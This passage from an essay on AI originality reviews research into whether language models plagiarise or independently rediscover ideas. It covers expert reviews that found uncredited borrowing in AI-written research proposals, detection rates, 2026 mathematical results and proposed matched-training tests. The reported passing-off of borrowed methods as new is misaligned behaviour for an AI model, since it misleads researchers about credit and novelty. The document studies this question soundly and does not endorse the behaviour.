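Judging whether two ideas are the same is harder outside mathematics. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents about language processing and machine learning. Most were proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study, and the rest were showcase examples from two earlier projects.

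The experts judged 36% of the documents to be copies of earlier methods or to borrow heavily from them without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, and they confirmed the experts' claims for 24% of all the documents. In one proposal, a "resonance graph" plays the same role as the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the other steps match too.

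These figures don't measure how much the borrowing exceeded what would happen by chance. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, and they did not examine human-written proposals in the same way. They may have been too suspicious, since researchers whose work had supposedly been copied sharply lowered the score in four cases. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources.

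It is also unclear whether the borrowing involved memory. The program that produced the new proposals first searched for relevant papers and gave them to the model. If the source was among them, the model could have copied it from its context window, which would be closer to paraphrasing an open book than to cryptomnesia.

Gupta and Pruthi tested more directly whether models recognise a borrowed idea. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 real papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models detected the plagiarism.

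| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **From memory alone** | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| **With a literature search** | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| **With the original paper shown** | 88.8% | 89.0% |

Both models could usually identify the similarity when given both texts, but they seldom identified the plagiarism from memory. This resembles the failure in a generate-new task, where people don't recognise an old idea as old. But some of the papers may never have been in the models' training text, in which case the models could not have recognised them from memory.

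The gap between the two models in the first row is also hard to interpret. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that GPT-4o did better because it had written the disguised versions. It can't have remembered writing them, since producing text doesn't change a model's weights. It may have been more likely to call any proposal plagiarised. All 480 proposals were plagiarised, so the test could not measure false accusations.

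### Could the models have found the results themselves?

AI has since settled famous problems that had no earlier solution to recall, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

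The unit distance result is especially hard to attribute to recall. Erdős posed the question in 1946 and often said he believed the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) points out that finding the answer meant seriously trying to prove him wrong. Physics World describes another Erdős problem, which people had worked on for 60 years. A model solved it in less than a page by abandoning the probability-based approach they had all started from.

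If models can solve such problems, they can presumably also rediscover published solutions, so overlap alone doesn't show copying. Mossel argues that a scientific result is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate. But a near-duplicate would show only that the model was trained on the result, and the model might have reached the same answer anyway.

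Still, a model's ability to find a result doesn't prove that it did so unaided, just as Harrison's talent didn't prove that he hadn't borrowed a tune. The systems that solved the famous problems were also newer than the one Feng and colleagues tested. Even a new theorem can rest on someone else's ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, and according to Liu, some specialists thought that important steps might derive from research they had not yet published, which a literature search would not find.

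Measuring how unusual a proof is does not show whether a model copied it either. *PriorProof* (2026) compares the techniques in a computer-checked proof with those in the library that existed when the proof was written. But a model can reach a standard proof by itself or copy an unusual one from an obscure source.

### Training with and without the earlier solution

A decisive test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the earlier solution, and check whether both produce it. This would apply the counterfactual definition of a causal source.

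In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) have already built matched models of this kind to study memorisation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on ordinary web text, and matching versions on the same text with added passages such as book extracts and invented biographies. They randomly chose whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that matched the passages. The additions made up at most 0.08% of the training text and did not harm the models' general abilities.

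For mathematical discovery, the test could work like this:

1. Mathematicians supply 200 problems with solutions that they have never published or posted online.
2. Researchers randomly divide the solutions into two sets. They add the first set to one model's training text and the second set to the other's, so that each model serves as the twin for the solutions it did not see.
3. Both models try all 200 problems without access to a search engine.
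4. Judges who don't know which model saw which solution decide whether each answer uses the mathematicians' argument.
5. The researchers ask each model whether its solution is new and, if not, where it came from.

Suppose the models reproduce the original argument for 60% of the problems whose solutions they saw in training, and for 24% of the problems whose solutions they did not see. Then 24% is the rate of independent rediscovery. In the first group, at least 36 of every 60 reproduced solutions depended on the models having seen them, though the researchers could not tell which ones.

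The experiment should vary the number of copies, as *Hubble* did. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training text, and that models can forget passages they saw only early in training. A solution on a single web page might therefore have little effect on a very large model. The main practical difficulty is that models as small as those in *Hubble* probably can't solve research problems, while training two leading models for one experiment would be extremely expensive. Easier problems would help, but models would also rediscover their solutions independently more often.

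Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes an alternative that needs fewer resources and starts from a finished model. Researchers would make the model unlearn a theorem, along with every paraphrase, lemma and chain of reasoning that leads to it, and then ask it to prove the theorem again. Success would be good evidence that the model can find the proof without recalling it, provided the unlearning had removed the knowledge and not just suppressed it. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model would also have lost lemmas it might need to work out the proof. Yang has not yet tried the method.

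Mossel suggests another rough comparison, based on knowledge cutoffs, which is to check whether models do better on older results than on recent ones. Problem 935 is a single example in which a model's answer matched a solution that appeared too late for training. More such examples would help, although recent problems may also differ from older ones in difficulty.

Only the last step of the matched test bears on whether a model takes a reproduced solution to be new. If models called reproduced solutions new less often when the solutions were in their training data, that would show some memory of them. If models called them new equally often in both cases, but still recognised other familiar results, that behaviour would be about as close to cryptomnesia as an outside observer could establish.
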